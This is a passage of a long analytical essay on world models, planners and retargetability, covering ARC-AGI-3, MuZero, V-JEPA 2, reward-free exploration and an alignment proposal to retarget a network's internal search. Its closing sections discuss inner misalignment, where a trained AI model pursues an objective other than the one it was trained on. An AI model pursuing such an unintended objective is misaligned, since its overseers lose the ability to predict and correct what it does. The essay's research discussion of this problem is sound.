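In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the whole difference to this surrounding software, since both setups use the same model. That is a fair objection to quoting the higher figure alone, but it matters less to the effort of changing domains, because the software was not written for any particular game. The gap suggests that the notes left out much of what Astra had worked out about a game.

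GPT-6 Astra's best run in the adapted setup cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. Its best run in the standard setup cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. So, at least for a small puzzle, getting a new world model from the machine still costs more than getting one from a person. However, Astra usually needed less experience of the game. At its highest reasoning setting in the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

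Cheaper systems are also improving. Tufa Labs won a 2025 preview of the benchmark with 12.58 per cent, using a small neural network trained to predict which actions would change the picture. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won this year's competition with 72.56 per cent, using a system that runs offline. Competitors may build systems specifically for these games, so some of the adaptation happens before the first move. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers of general models could do something similar by training on large numbers of lookalike games. Keeping the test games private makes this harder but can't rule it out.

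### Adaptation without a separate goal

Astra's notes described each game in its own compact code, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps it planned to take. In a further experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run programs, and it wrote a world model, a search engine and a test for a maze game with guards that nobody had described to it. One program found routes, one was for combat, one predicted the guards' patrols, and one compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the screen.

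Astra's result is the most impressive so far in moving a planner to a new domain. GPS's programmers needed to know its internal workings to add trigonometry, and PDDL planners need someone to write the domain file, whereas Astra needed only the game and a few hundred dollars. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a long-standing advocate of symbolic world models, welcomed the result but pointed out that outsiders don't know how robust the ability is or how the system works.

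A perfect score still does not show that Astra contains a fixed search engine with a replaceable goal. The benchmark counts actions in the game, not the thinking behind them. A system that writes a new model and hands it to an unchanging search process could get the same score as one whose whole way of choosing actions changes from game to game. In the maze, Astra wrote new search programs along with the model. Some more general process must have led it to write them, but the score does not show whether that process keeps its goal separate from everything else.

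The player also gets no goal beyond an instruction to win, so it must discover what counts as winning. Later levels present new layouts and combinations of rules to test whether knowledge of the game carries over, but the benchmark never changes the aim while keeping a game's rules the same.

An experimenter could test goal change directly by letting a system learn a game and then giving it a different goal, such as moving every piece into one corner. If the system had learned the rules separately from the original goal, it should need little or no further exploration. Fikes and Nilsson ran a test of this kind in 1971 by giving STRIPS three goals and one set of operators.

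## MuZero and V-JEPA 2: learned models for one reward and for many goals

STRIPS could plan for three goals with one set of operators because the operators described what a robot could do, regardless of the goal. A neural network can learn a world model from experience, without anyone writing down actions and their effects, but what it learns depends on what its designers train it to predict. A model trained to predict only what matters for one goal can be excellent for that goal and fail when the goal changes. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has a model of this kind. V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta, learned to predict video without any goal, and its developers then used it to plan a robot's movements towards many goals.

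### How MuZero learns a game

MuZero uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, such as points in a video game or a win at chess. The value of a position is the total reward that the program can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, had reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by searching through possible moves with the exact rules of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the rules away and had MuZero learn a substitute from play. It has three learned functions:

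- **Representation** turns the board, or the latest screen images, into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers.
- **Dynamics** takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- **Prediction** takes a hidden state and returns its value and a policy.

MuZero chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search inside this model. The search starts from the hidden state for the current position and simulates sequences of actions with the dynamics function. The predicted policy determines which actions the search tries first, and the predicted values estimate how good the resulting positions are. MuZero ran 800 of these simulations per move in the board games and 50 in the video games.

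To train, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and runs its model forward five steps with the actions it took. It then adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match how the game went, and the predicted policy matches the search's choices. Nothing else constrains the hidden state, so it need not resemble the real position or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

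MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. In Go, its model still worked well when the search ran for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

The same algorithm worked for all these games, so switching games required almost no new code, but it did require a great deal of training. MuZero's record Atari scores took 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at the usual 60 frames per second. A version that reanalyzed recordings of earlier play used 200 million frames, or about 39 days.

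Changing MuZero's goal also takes a lot of work. Its reward, value and policy predictions all depend on the goal, so a user would have to replace all three, whereas the user of a planner that reads PDDL replaces one line. The search procedure could stay the same, and the rest of the model might too, depending on what the hidden states contain.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise account of what such a model has to get right. Their definition uses the Bellman update, a standard step in calculating values. For a policy π and a function *v* that gives every state a value, the update for a state *s* is

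T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where *a* is the action that the policy chooses, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and every function in those sets. They may disagree about everything else.

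Suppose a van stands at a junction. Road 1 leads to the house, road 2 to the shop and road 3 to the depot, and the trip ends on arrival. The goal is to reach the house, so the house has a value of 1 and the shop and depot each have a value of 0. A learned model swaps the destinations of roads 2 and 3. The table gives the update for each road, with γ = 0.9 and no reward for the drive itself.

| Road | Real destination | Destination in the model | Goal is the house: reality and model | Goal is the shop: reality | Goal is the shop: model |
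|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | House | House | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Shop | Depot | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | Depot | Shop | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The model is perfect for the first goal, since every update agrees with reality and the planner always takes road 1. When the goal changes to the shop, the planner takes road 3 and arrives at the depot. More training on the first goal would not correct this, because the mistake never causes an error in the predicted values. A model that merged the shop and the depot into one state, "not the house", would also be perfect for the first goal, but a planner using it to find the shop could only guess between roads 2 and 3.

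It makes sense to build value-equivalent models because a network has limited capacity and, in most environments, most of the detail is irrelevant to the task. When Grimm and colleagues restricted the size of their models in several small test environments, the value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible.

They also showed how adding goals narrows the choice of models. With S states and A actions, a full list of transition probabilities contains S × A × (S − 1) free numbers, or 39,600 for 100 states and four actions. Suppose we require the right updates for a set of policies that between them try every action, and for *k* value functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The requirement can leave as many as

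S(SA − Ak)

numbers undetermined. Ten value functions can leave 36,000 open, but a hundred leave none, and then only the true model is left. Training on enough sufficiently different values would therefore turn a specialized model into a general one. Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero, which learns from many policies and many values in the course of its training, might come close to this for the purposes of planning.

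### Searching without the learned policy

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far MuZero's model could be trusted. The researchers trained 80 copies of MuZero on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

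For the actions that MuZero tended to choose, its model's predictions were almost exact one or two steps ahead, but the error grew with every further step. He et al. tested every sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the other two, and found that the less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. Models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that MuZero learned later, clearly so in the first two tasks. This makes it hard for a search to find a better policy, because the model may not predict that it is better.

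In a further experiment, the researchers removed the learned policy that normally guides the search, so that it considered all actions equally. They also replaced the learned values with random play inside the model, to measure what the model contributed by itself. This free search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than the same search with the real rules, and failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. With the learned policy restored, planning improved on that policy in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout.

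He et al. concluded that MuZero's learned policy saves time, as a heuristic should, and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. This makes MuZero's parts harder to separate than a diagram suggests. As Wentworth argued, a heuristic that depends on the environment can serve many goals, but MuZero's comes from a policy for a single goal, and the search fails without it.

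The experiments changed the policy but not the reward, so they are indirect evidence about goal change. Still, a new goal normally calls for actions that the old policy avoided. If someone wanted MuZero to lose at chess, the predicted rewards would only need their signs reversed, and the hidden states must already contain a lot of information about who is winning. But the search would soon reach positions where both players were giving away their pieces, and MuZero would have seen few of those.

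He et al. warn that their results may not apply to programs with additional training objectives. EfficientZero is one such program. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it extends MuZero by also training the model to predict its own next hidden state, an objective that doesn't use the reward. V-JEPA 2 drops the reward and relies on predictions of this kind.

### V-JEPA 2: a picture as the goal

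Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, a network learned to predict hidden parts of the picture in more than a million hours of internet video. It predicted features rather than pixels. Features are lists of numbers that one part of the network, the encoder, computes for each patch of the picture. Predicting features lets the network ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every blade of grass.

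Internet video shows what happens but not which commands would make a robot do it. For the second stage, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection, in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and the training used no rewards or task labels. The predictor takes the features of the current picture, the position of the gripper and a proposed movement, and returns the features of the next picture.

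The user gives the robot a goal by showing it a photograph of the desired result. The planner then does the following:

1. It encodes the current view and the goal photograph.
2. It draws 800 possible movements at random and uses the predictor to work out what the camera would see after each.
3. It scores each movement by the distance between the predicted features and those of the goal, and keeps the best ones.
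4. It draws new movements close to the best ones, and repeats this ten times in all.
5. The robot carries out the movement, takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

This search method, the cross-entropy method, dates from the 1990s and is not specific to robots. Here only the photograph specifies the goal, so changing the goal takes one new photograph and no training.

The team tested the system on arms of the same make in two laboratories that do not appear in the recordings. They ran each task ten times in each laboratory, and each figure below is the average over the two. Octo, the comparison system, also accepts goal photographs, but it maps pictures directly to movements without searching.

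| Task | Goal photographs | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a place | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 1 | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 1 | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 1 | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 3 | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 3 | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so small differences mean little. V-JEPA 2 scored higher at picking up a cup and moving it than at just grasping it, for example, but the longer task is probably not easier. Its lead over Octo is much larger than that gap in most rows, and it used one set of weights for every task.

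The tasks in the last two rows needed more human help than the others. The planner looked only a short way ahead, and moving straight towards the final photograph fails if the gripper must first fetch the cup. So the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The planner worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the final one for four. A person had therefore done the part of the planning that STRIPS did for Shakey, working out that the robot must fetch the box before it can deliver it.

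Assran and colleagues report other weaknesses. The predictor has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move, and the base of the robot is often out of view. The team tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. In one test, the best movement according to the model had the right direction but only about half the right length, though this error matters less because the robot gets a new camera image after each movement. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task took nearly five minutes of computing. When the team ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a model that generates full video, a single movement took four minutes to plan, and the robot never managed to pick up an object and put it elsewhere.

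A photograph is also a limited way to express a goal. A goal in classical planning fixes a few variables and leaves the rest free, whereas a photograph includes everything in view, such as the position of the arm and the other objects on the table. Someone who only cares that the cup is on the left still has to produce a picture that shows a position for everything else. A photograph cannot specify that the robot should move slowly or avoid passing over the laptop on its way.

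### One photograph and more data

The strongest successor so far, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), does without the intermediate pictures. It uses a newer version of the same encoder, with predictors of many sizes trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 types of robot, more than a hundred times as many hours as before. The largest predictor has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 300 million in V-JEPA 2. The table gives success rates on a real arm. The two π models are policies that turn a written instruction directly into movements.

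| System | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | One photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | One photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues caution that RoboJEPA can't be compared like for like with V-JEPA 2 or the π models, because the training and the form of the goals differ. Each model's results across tasks are more informative. π₀.₅ did best on the hardest task but failed at lifting, which is the first half of that task. The researchers suspect this is because the word "lift" is rare in its training data. RoboJEPA doesn't depend on how often people asked for a task in the recordings, as long as the recordings show what the movements do. Its results get worse as the tasks get longer, as expected of a planner.

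More training made more goals achievable, in a regular order. In a simulated kitchen, the predictors could guide the gripper to a place after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰, and guide it round an obstacle after around 10²¹. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²². The planner accepts a photograph of a pushed object as a goal at any of these stages, so the user gets no warning when the model cannot predict pushing. A PDDL planner would at least reject a goal that mentioned an unknown predicate.

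The training method mattered as well as the amount. The team first trained the predictors to look only two steps ahead on their own output, and small models often beat larger ones on the obstacle task. After the team extended this to ten steps in the last phase of training, success rose steadily with computation. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) found on different robot-arm tasks that the distance between features gives poor guidance when the robot is still far from the goal. Replacing only the predictor raised the success rate on those tasks from 35.2 to 58.3 per cent.

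These systems make it easy to change goals, but mostly within the domains they were trained on. V-JEPA 2 worked in new rooms and with new objects, though the arm was a familiar type and the tasks took place on a table. RoboJEPA has a separate input layer for the commands of each robot in its training data, so a robot with different controls would need a new layer and recordings to train it. In planning terms, this is a domain change, and the people who steer the robot for the recordings do part of the work that a modeller used to do.

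### How much exploration an unknown goal requires

MuZero's experience came from pursuing one reward, while V-JEPA 2 learned from recordings that served no single goal. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) analyzed mathematically how much more experience the second approach needs. They divided the problem into two phases. The agent first explores an unknown environment without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must find a nearly optimal policy from the data it has, without exploring further.

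The results apply to environments with finitely many states (S) and actions (A), where the agent always sees its current state. The agent explores in episodes of H steps, and its final policy may fall short of the best possible total reward by at most ε. If the agent knows the reward from the start, it needs on the order of H²SA/ε² episodes. If it must be ready for any reward chosen later, it needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε², which is S times as many.

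The extra factor has the same source as the van's mistake at the junction. An agent planning for one known reward only needs to learn how good the outcome of each action is on average, which is one number for each pair of state and action. A reward given later could assign different values to any two outcomes, so the agent has to learn the probability of each of the S possible next states. Jin and colleagues prove the lower limit with environments in which an action leads to one of many end states with almost equal probabilities. An examiner can choose rewards for the end states so that the agent plans well only if it has learned those probabilities accurately.

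They also give a method of exploring that comes close to the limit. The agent sets an artificial reward for reaching each state in turn, learns policies that get there, and then collects data by running these policies at random. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, since they hardly affect the result for any reward. The agent then estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and any standard planning algorithm can use them with any reward. So the theory contains a fixed search algorithm, a model and a replaceable goal, and all the extra work is in the exploration.

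Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent would need less data if it had to handle only a limited number of rewards, fixed in advance but hidden from it. Zhang, Ma and Singla showed that it would in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For N such rewards, the data needed grows with the logarithm of N and only in proportion to the number of states, S. The table compares the lower bounds for an environment with 100 states, four actions, episodes of ten steps and an allowed shortfall of 0.2. The formulas omit constant factors, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

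| What the agent must be ready for | Order of the number of episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | H²SA/ε² | 1 million |
| 1,000 hidden rewards, fixed beforehand | log(N) H²SA/ε² | 6.9 million |
| 1,000,000 hidden rewards, fixed beforehand | log(N) H²SA/ε² | 13.8 million |
| Any reward, chosen afterwards | H²S²A/ε² | 100 million |

The reward-free exploration methods of Jin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have guarantees with H⁵ in place of H², which in this example is a thousand times more. Even so, a thousandfold increase in the number of goals only doubles the exploration needed, whereas learning each task separately would multiply it by a thousand. The two results are also consistent, because log N does not reach 100 until there are about 10⁴³ rewards. A robot given a long list of ordinary errands does not need the full factor of S. An agent needs it only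 if it must be ready for a number of goals that grows exponentially with the number of states, or for an opponent who studies its data and then picks the goal it is worst prepared for.

The assumption of a finite list of states is harder to accept. The delivery service with one parcel has 12 states, so preparing for every goal would take about 12 times as much exploration as preparing for one. With ten parcels it has more than three million, and under the theory each must be learned separately, although a parcel behaves the same way wherever the other nine are. PDDL's action templates express that regularity in one line, and neural networks can learn some of it. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) studies environments where a known set of *d* features captures such regularities in a simple way. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports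 that the exploration needed is then of the order of d³H⁶/ε², however many states there are. No comparable formula covers V-JEPA 2, whose features were learned from a million hours of video.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent exploring for one reward may neglect parts of the environment that matter only for other tasks. This matches a finding by He and colleagues that MuZero's model was least accurate for actions the agent seldom took.

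### Agents that can pursue many goals

The designers of each system discussed so far gave it a separate world model. Octo has none, yet it accepts a new goal as readily as V-JEPA 2 does. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody built one in.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees everything, the probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent is simply a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Goals can be sequences of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often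 as the best possible agent would. Then its policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability *P* in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, we extract the model by giving the agent goals that involve a choice. Suppose we want to know how often a robot succeeds at grasping a cup. We tell the robot that it can either press a red button and then succeed in at most 60 of its next 100 attempts, or press a green button and then succeed in more than 60. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result. If we repeat this with other thresholds, the threshold at which it switches buttons indicates its success rate, so we don't have to look inside the robot or watch it grasp anything.

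The table gives the largest possible error for an agent that does at least 90 per cent as well as the best one.

| True probability | 11 subgoals | 101 subgoals | 10,001 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.0047 | 0.00047 |

With about a hundred subgoals, the guarantee is useful for common events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error can be nearly five times that probability, so a competent agent could have never learned that the event happens. World models written as code had similar trouble with rare rules.

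Few real agents reach 90 per cent on every goal in such a large class. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and each agent failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error. As the agents learned to handle longer sequences, this error shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only in part.

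The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals all concern the very next state. Such an agent can be optimal by picking the action most likely to lead to the goal state. It makes the same choice whether that action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the alternative 10 per cent, or the figures are 60 and 50. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can recover even rough limits on the probabilities from such an agent. With longer goals, the agent has to weigh a likely first step against an unlikely second one, so it needs more than a ranking of actions. MuZero plans well ahead, but the theorem does not apply to it either, because the theorem requires success at many goals and MuZero has only one for each game. It can therefore play superbly with a model that is wrong about much of the environment.

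The theorem is about goal change, and Richens and colleagues argue that domain change requires strictly more knowledge. Suppose a van's fuel gauge always moves with the level in the tank. To plan for any goal in that van, the driver only needs to know that the two change together. If someone disconnects the gauge, the driver also needs to know that the gauge depends on the tank and not the reverse, and may not be able to learn this from the intact van's transition probabilities. In an earlier paper, Richens and Tom Everitt had shown that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned what causes what.

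Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and every goal would meet all the theorem's conditions. The two-button method could extract an accurate world model from this table, although the table would contain no search engine and would never compare plans.

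## What the record does to the definition of an optimizer

The enormous table of actions would accept new goals as readily as any planner, although it never searches. STRIPS without its operators would be the reverse, a complete search engine that could not achieve anything. If an optimizer is a system that readily accepts new goals, the table qualifies and the bare engine does not, which is awkward for anyone who meant the definition to pick out engines. The history of planning suggests a more general argument:

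1. An optimizer is a system that people can cheaply give new goals.
2. In classical planning, a new kind of task needed a new world model as well as a new goal.
3. The world model accounted for much of the cost.
4. So cheap retargeting belongs to an engine together with a model and a class of goals, and not to the engine alone.

Plenty of evidence shows that new tasks needed new models. GPS required a task environment for each subject, one set of STRIPS operators served three goals but only in Shakey's rooms, adding an island to the missionaries puzzle could require rewriting it, and FF solved tasks from later competitions with domain files that other people had written. How much of the cost comes from the model depends on what we count. A domain file is a tiny fraction of a planner's text, but on Deep Space 1 the planner's model led to far more problem reports than its engine. Nobody published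 a separate cost for that model, so the evidence supports no claim stronger than "much of the cost".

Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Planning researchers would readily accept the two historical claims, and Geffner already defines a solver by the type of model it accepts. Wentworth can accept them too, because he calls retargetability the key property of general-purpose search, not of optimizers in general, and treats model-building as a separate job. Flint uses retargetability only as one measure of an optimizing system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer without mentioning retargetability. The argument therefore works best against someone who uses retargetability both to identify the search inside a system and to predict that the whole system will achieve whatever goal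 it receives.

### Search without the model

One can defend the definition by arguing that it covers only search. The effort of making a map doesn't count against A*, and by the same reasoning the effort of writing a domain model shouldn't count against a planner's engine.

This defence succeeds, but the claim it defends is weaker than it looks. According to Wentworth, we can tell whether a search process is working by checking the consequences of its plan against the goal. That requires either a model or a trial in the real world. The two can give different results, as they did when a plan that was perfect according to the planner's model stranded the delivery van.

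Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, separates these two kinds of success in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). In the first sense, an optimizer is a program that solves a mathematical optimization problem. In the second, it is something that pushes its surroundings in a particular direction, as people do. A program that solves systems of linear constraints is an optimizer in the first sense, but if we connected it to the controls of a video game, we would have no reason to expect its output to win. A simple reinforcement learner that stores a score for each action in a table may learn to win, even though it runs no optimization algorithm when it chooses a move. Skalse thinks some arguments about AI risk move from the first sense to the second without an explanation.

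One commenter suggested that the difference between the two senses is knowledge of the environment. A SAT solver searches for values that make a logical formula true, and by itself it optimizes nothing outside the computer. If someone encoded how the world changes as a formula and asked for actions that achieve a goal, the same solver would look like an optimizer in the second sense. The Causal Calculator used this approach on a small scale for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

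This matters for Wentworth's prediction that an AI system might gain abilities rapidly once it learns general-purpose search. A planner's engine achieves only as much as its model allows, so a sudden gain is most plausible in a system that already has a good model of its surroundings and lacks only a way to plan with it. Similarly, Wentworth expects the gain especially if the system has first learned many general heuristics.

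### One model for one world

Classical planners needed new models partly because their designers gave them narrow ones. A real agent lives in one world, so perhaps a single large model could serve all its goals. On this view, designers have to change the domain mostly because their models are too small. If the delivery model had included fuel from the start, for example, a request for a full tank would have changed only the goal.

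Kumar, Fishman and colleagues (2020), in *Task Scoping*, call a model open-scope if it is rich enough to describe any task the agent may have to solve. In Minecraft, such a model must cover weapons, shelter and cooking, although an agent making a bed needs none of these. The extra content slows planning. One planner took more than 57 minutes to find the best plan for a Minecraft task with about 10¹³⁵ states. Deleting everything irrelevant to the task cut the number of states by more than 100 orders of magnitude, and the planner then finished in just over three and a half minutes.

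The usual reply to the one-world objection is that someone must still decide what is relevant to each task. Kumar and colleagues show that a program can make much of this decision. It works backwards from the goal:

1. Keep the variables that the goal mentions, and the actions that change them.
2. Look at the preconditions of those actions. Ignore a precondition if it is already true and none of the remaining actions could disturb it.
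3. Add the variables in the other preconditions to the list, and repeat until there is nothing to add.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this pruning with a playroom in which an agent can frighten a toy monkey by throwing a ball at a bell while music is playing. A button starts the music, but only if the lights are on. The program always leaves out the room's thermostat, and it can also leave out the music and the lights if the music is already playing. They prove that this kind of pruning preserves the best plans. In their Minecraft domain, it made planning more than 30 times as fast, including the time spent on pruning.

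If the model contains all the relevant facts, nobody has to select them by hand. But pruning cannot supply a fact that the modeller left out, and even very detailed models leave things out. *MinePlanner* (Hill, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes software that generates PDDL files from Minecraft worlds, including the blocks that have nothing to do with the goal. The hardest of its 45 tasks, building a log cabin, has more than 5,000 objects besides the ground, and a human player needed 1,268 actions to complete it. The planners tested could not handle thousands of objects.

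Yet this model is far simpler than the game. The ground is flat, there are no other characters, and the agent can cut down a tree without an axe. Hill and colleagues included only items that a player can place in the world, so nobody can ask for a pickaxe. They note that other characters, and items that disappear after a while, would violate the assumption that things stay as they are unless the agent acts. Adding these to the model would mean revising that assumption as well as extending the list of objects.

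Supporters of a single world model also expect it to need some preparation for each task. The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun has suggested that people and animals have one world model engine that is "dynamically configurable for the task at hand", VentureBeat reports. In the architecture he proposes for machines, a separate module called the configurator sets up the world model and other parts for each task, according to Meta AI. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. The training objective and the data largely determine what a learned model captures, as the contrast between MuZero and V-JEPA 2 shows.

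The one-world objection does show that whether a change counts as a goal change or a domain change depends on how large the model is. A larger model makes more goals easy to state, but it takes more work to build and, without pruning, more computation to search. For learned models, the results on reward-free exploration quantify part of that extra effort.

### Systems that build their own models

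A system can also build its own world model, as GPT-6 Astra did in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Someone could accept everything said here about GPS and STRIPS and still say that Astra as a whole is easy to retarget, even if no part of it is. Its search needs a model, and the model can't choose actions on its own.

Many people would regard this ability as the essence of an agent. In a review printed with *The ground of optimization*, the reviewer sums it up as "agency = optimization + learning" and argues that an agent can steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, pointed out that creatures often face unfamiliar problems, and even unfamiliar environments, which creates direct pressure towards generality if failure is fatal. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this.

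Systems that learn their own world models weaken the argument's second premise, which describes classical planners rather than all possible planners. But retargetability still depends on more than search. Astra's results come from small games, and a different class of worlds might require far more exploration. When we call such a system retargetable, we therefore have to specify the class of worlds as well as the class of goals.

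A theorem by Richens and colleagues gives another reason not to credit the engine alone. They compare it with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse planning, which derives the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own method recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to less general agents. Wide retargetability thus implies that the system, its designers or its training has already produced a world model.

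### Just Retarget the Search

Wentworth's plan for aligning AI, "Just Retarget the Search", is a test case for these distinctions because the system already has a model and only its goal changes. He assumes that a trained network contains a retargetable search process and that one of its internal concepts corresponds to what people want. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside a network, to find both and then point the search at the concept.

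If Wentworth's method worked, it would remove what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained system may pursue a different objective from the one used to train it. They imagine an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody would notice the difference until it met a blue door. With Wentworth's method, researchers could point the search at doors. They would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth also doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

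The method also requires the network to have a concept of a door. If every door it has seen is red, it may represent only "red door", leaving researchers no concept to select for doors of any colour. The first delivery model had the same problem with fuel. Wentworth expects to have to write the target in the network's own conceptual language, and thinks the user's intentions may be easier to express in it than human values. The network may also have a concept that is too vague to use as a goal.

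Commenters raised several further doubts. One thought that a trained network would probably not contain such a search, because search takes a lot of computation and training rewards efficiency. Another doubt was that most of the work may lie in coming up with plans, not in choosing among them. If a system considers ten plans and picks the best, changing the goal at the last step would only select the best of ten plans produced for a different goal.

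Wentworth's answer draws on general methods for producing heuristics. Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training does not select for internal search, still rejected Wentworth's argument that training favours search because search is compact. But the existence of these general methods moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained networks. The planning record supports both sides. FF recomputes its estimates for every goal it receives, as Wentworth would hope, but MuZero's search depended on guidance it had learned for a single goal.

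Retargeting also requires deciding which goal to change. A search that breaks a problem into smaller ones constantly creates new goals, and holding all of them fixed would cripple it. Wentworth would change only the outermost goal and let the search set the subgoals. The critic who had doubted the presence of search accepted that a network could have this structure, but still expected real systems to be much more specialized to their training tasks.

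*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The researchers found internal representations that predict where the network will walk and push boxes. By adding to these, they could make it take a longer route or push a box the long way round. This is good evidence that the network uses the representations to plan, but the edits left its goal unchanged. A test of retargeting in Wentworth's sense would give it a new goal, such as leaving every box in a corner, and check whether it worked out the pushes on its own.

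Even a successful edit might not last, because a system changes its model as it learns. Wentworth recognizes that the target may stop working if the system's concepts shift, and expects researchers would have to reset it regularly during training.

### The chess objection

A definition based on retargetability seems to exclude some obvious optimizers. In 2021 a member of LessWrong suggested that something is an optimizer if, for a wide range of other objectives, describing a change that would make it good at that objective takes far fewer words than describing a new system from scratch. Another member gave the example of a chess program full of chess-specific rules and opening moves. It optimizes, but would be hard to adapt to checkers, backgammon or Go. The proposer answered that the change doesn't have to be easy, as long as the old program helps. A programmer could replace the heuristics,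 the world model and the goal, and keep the planning algorithm.

This answer keeps the chess program within the definition by greatly loosening what counts as retargetable. If most of a system may change, calling it retargetable tells us little about how it would respond to a new goal. The objection also conflates a change of domain with a change of goal. Moving from chess to Go changes the domain, because the board, the pieces and the legal moves are all different. A goal change would keep the rules of chess and give the program a goal other than winning.

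One commenter on Wentworth's plan imagined asking Stockfish, a leading chess program, to have as many pawns as possible. Its search procedure and rules for legal moves could stay, but its methods of judging who is ahead would be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would be worthless. The program could be switched to the new goal quickly, but to play well for it, it would need a new way of judging positions, which might take as much work to build as the old one did. Wentworth's examples of heuristics that survive a change of goal, such as distance on a map, come from goals that resemble each other.

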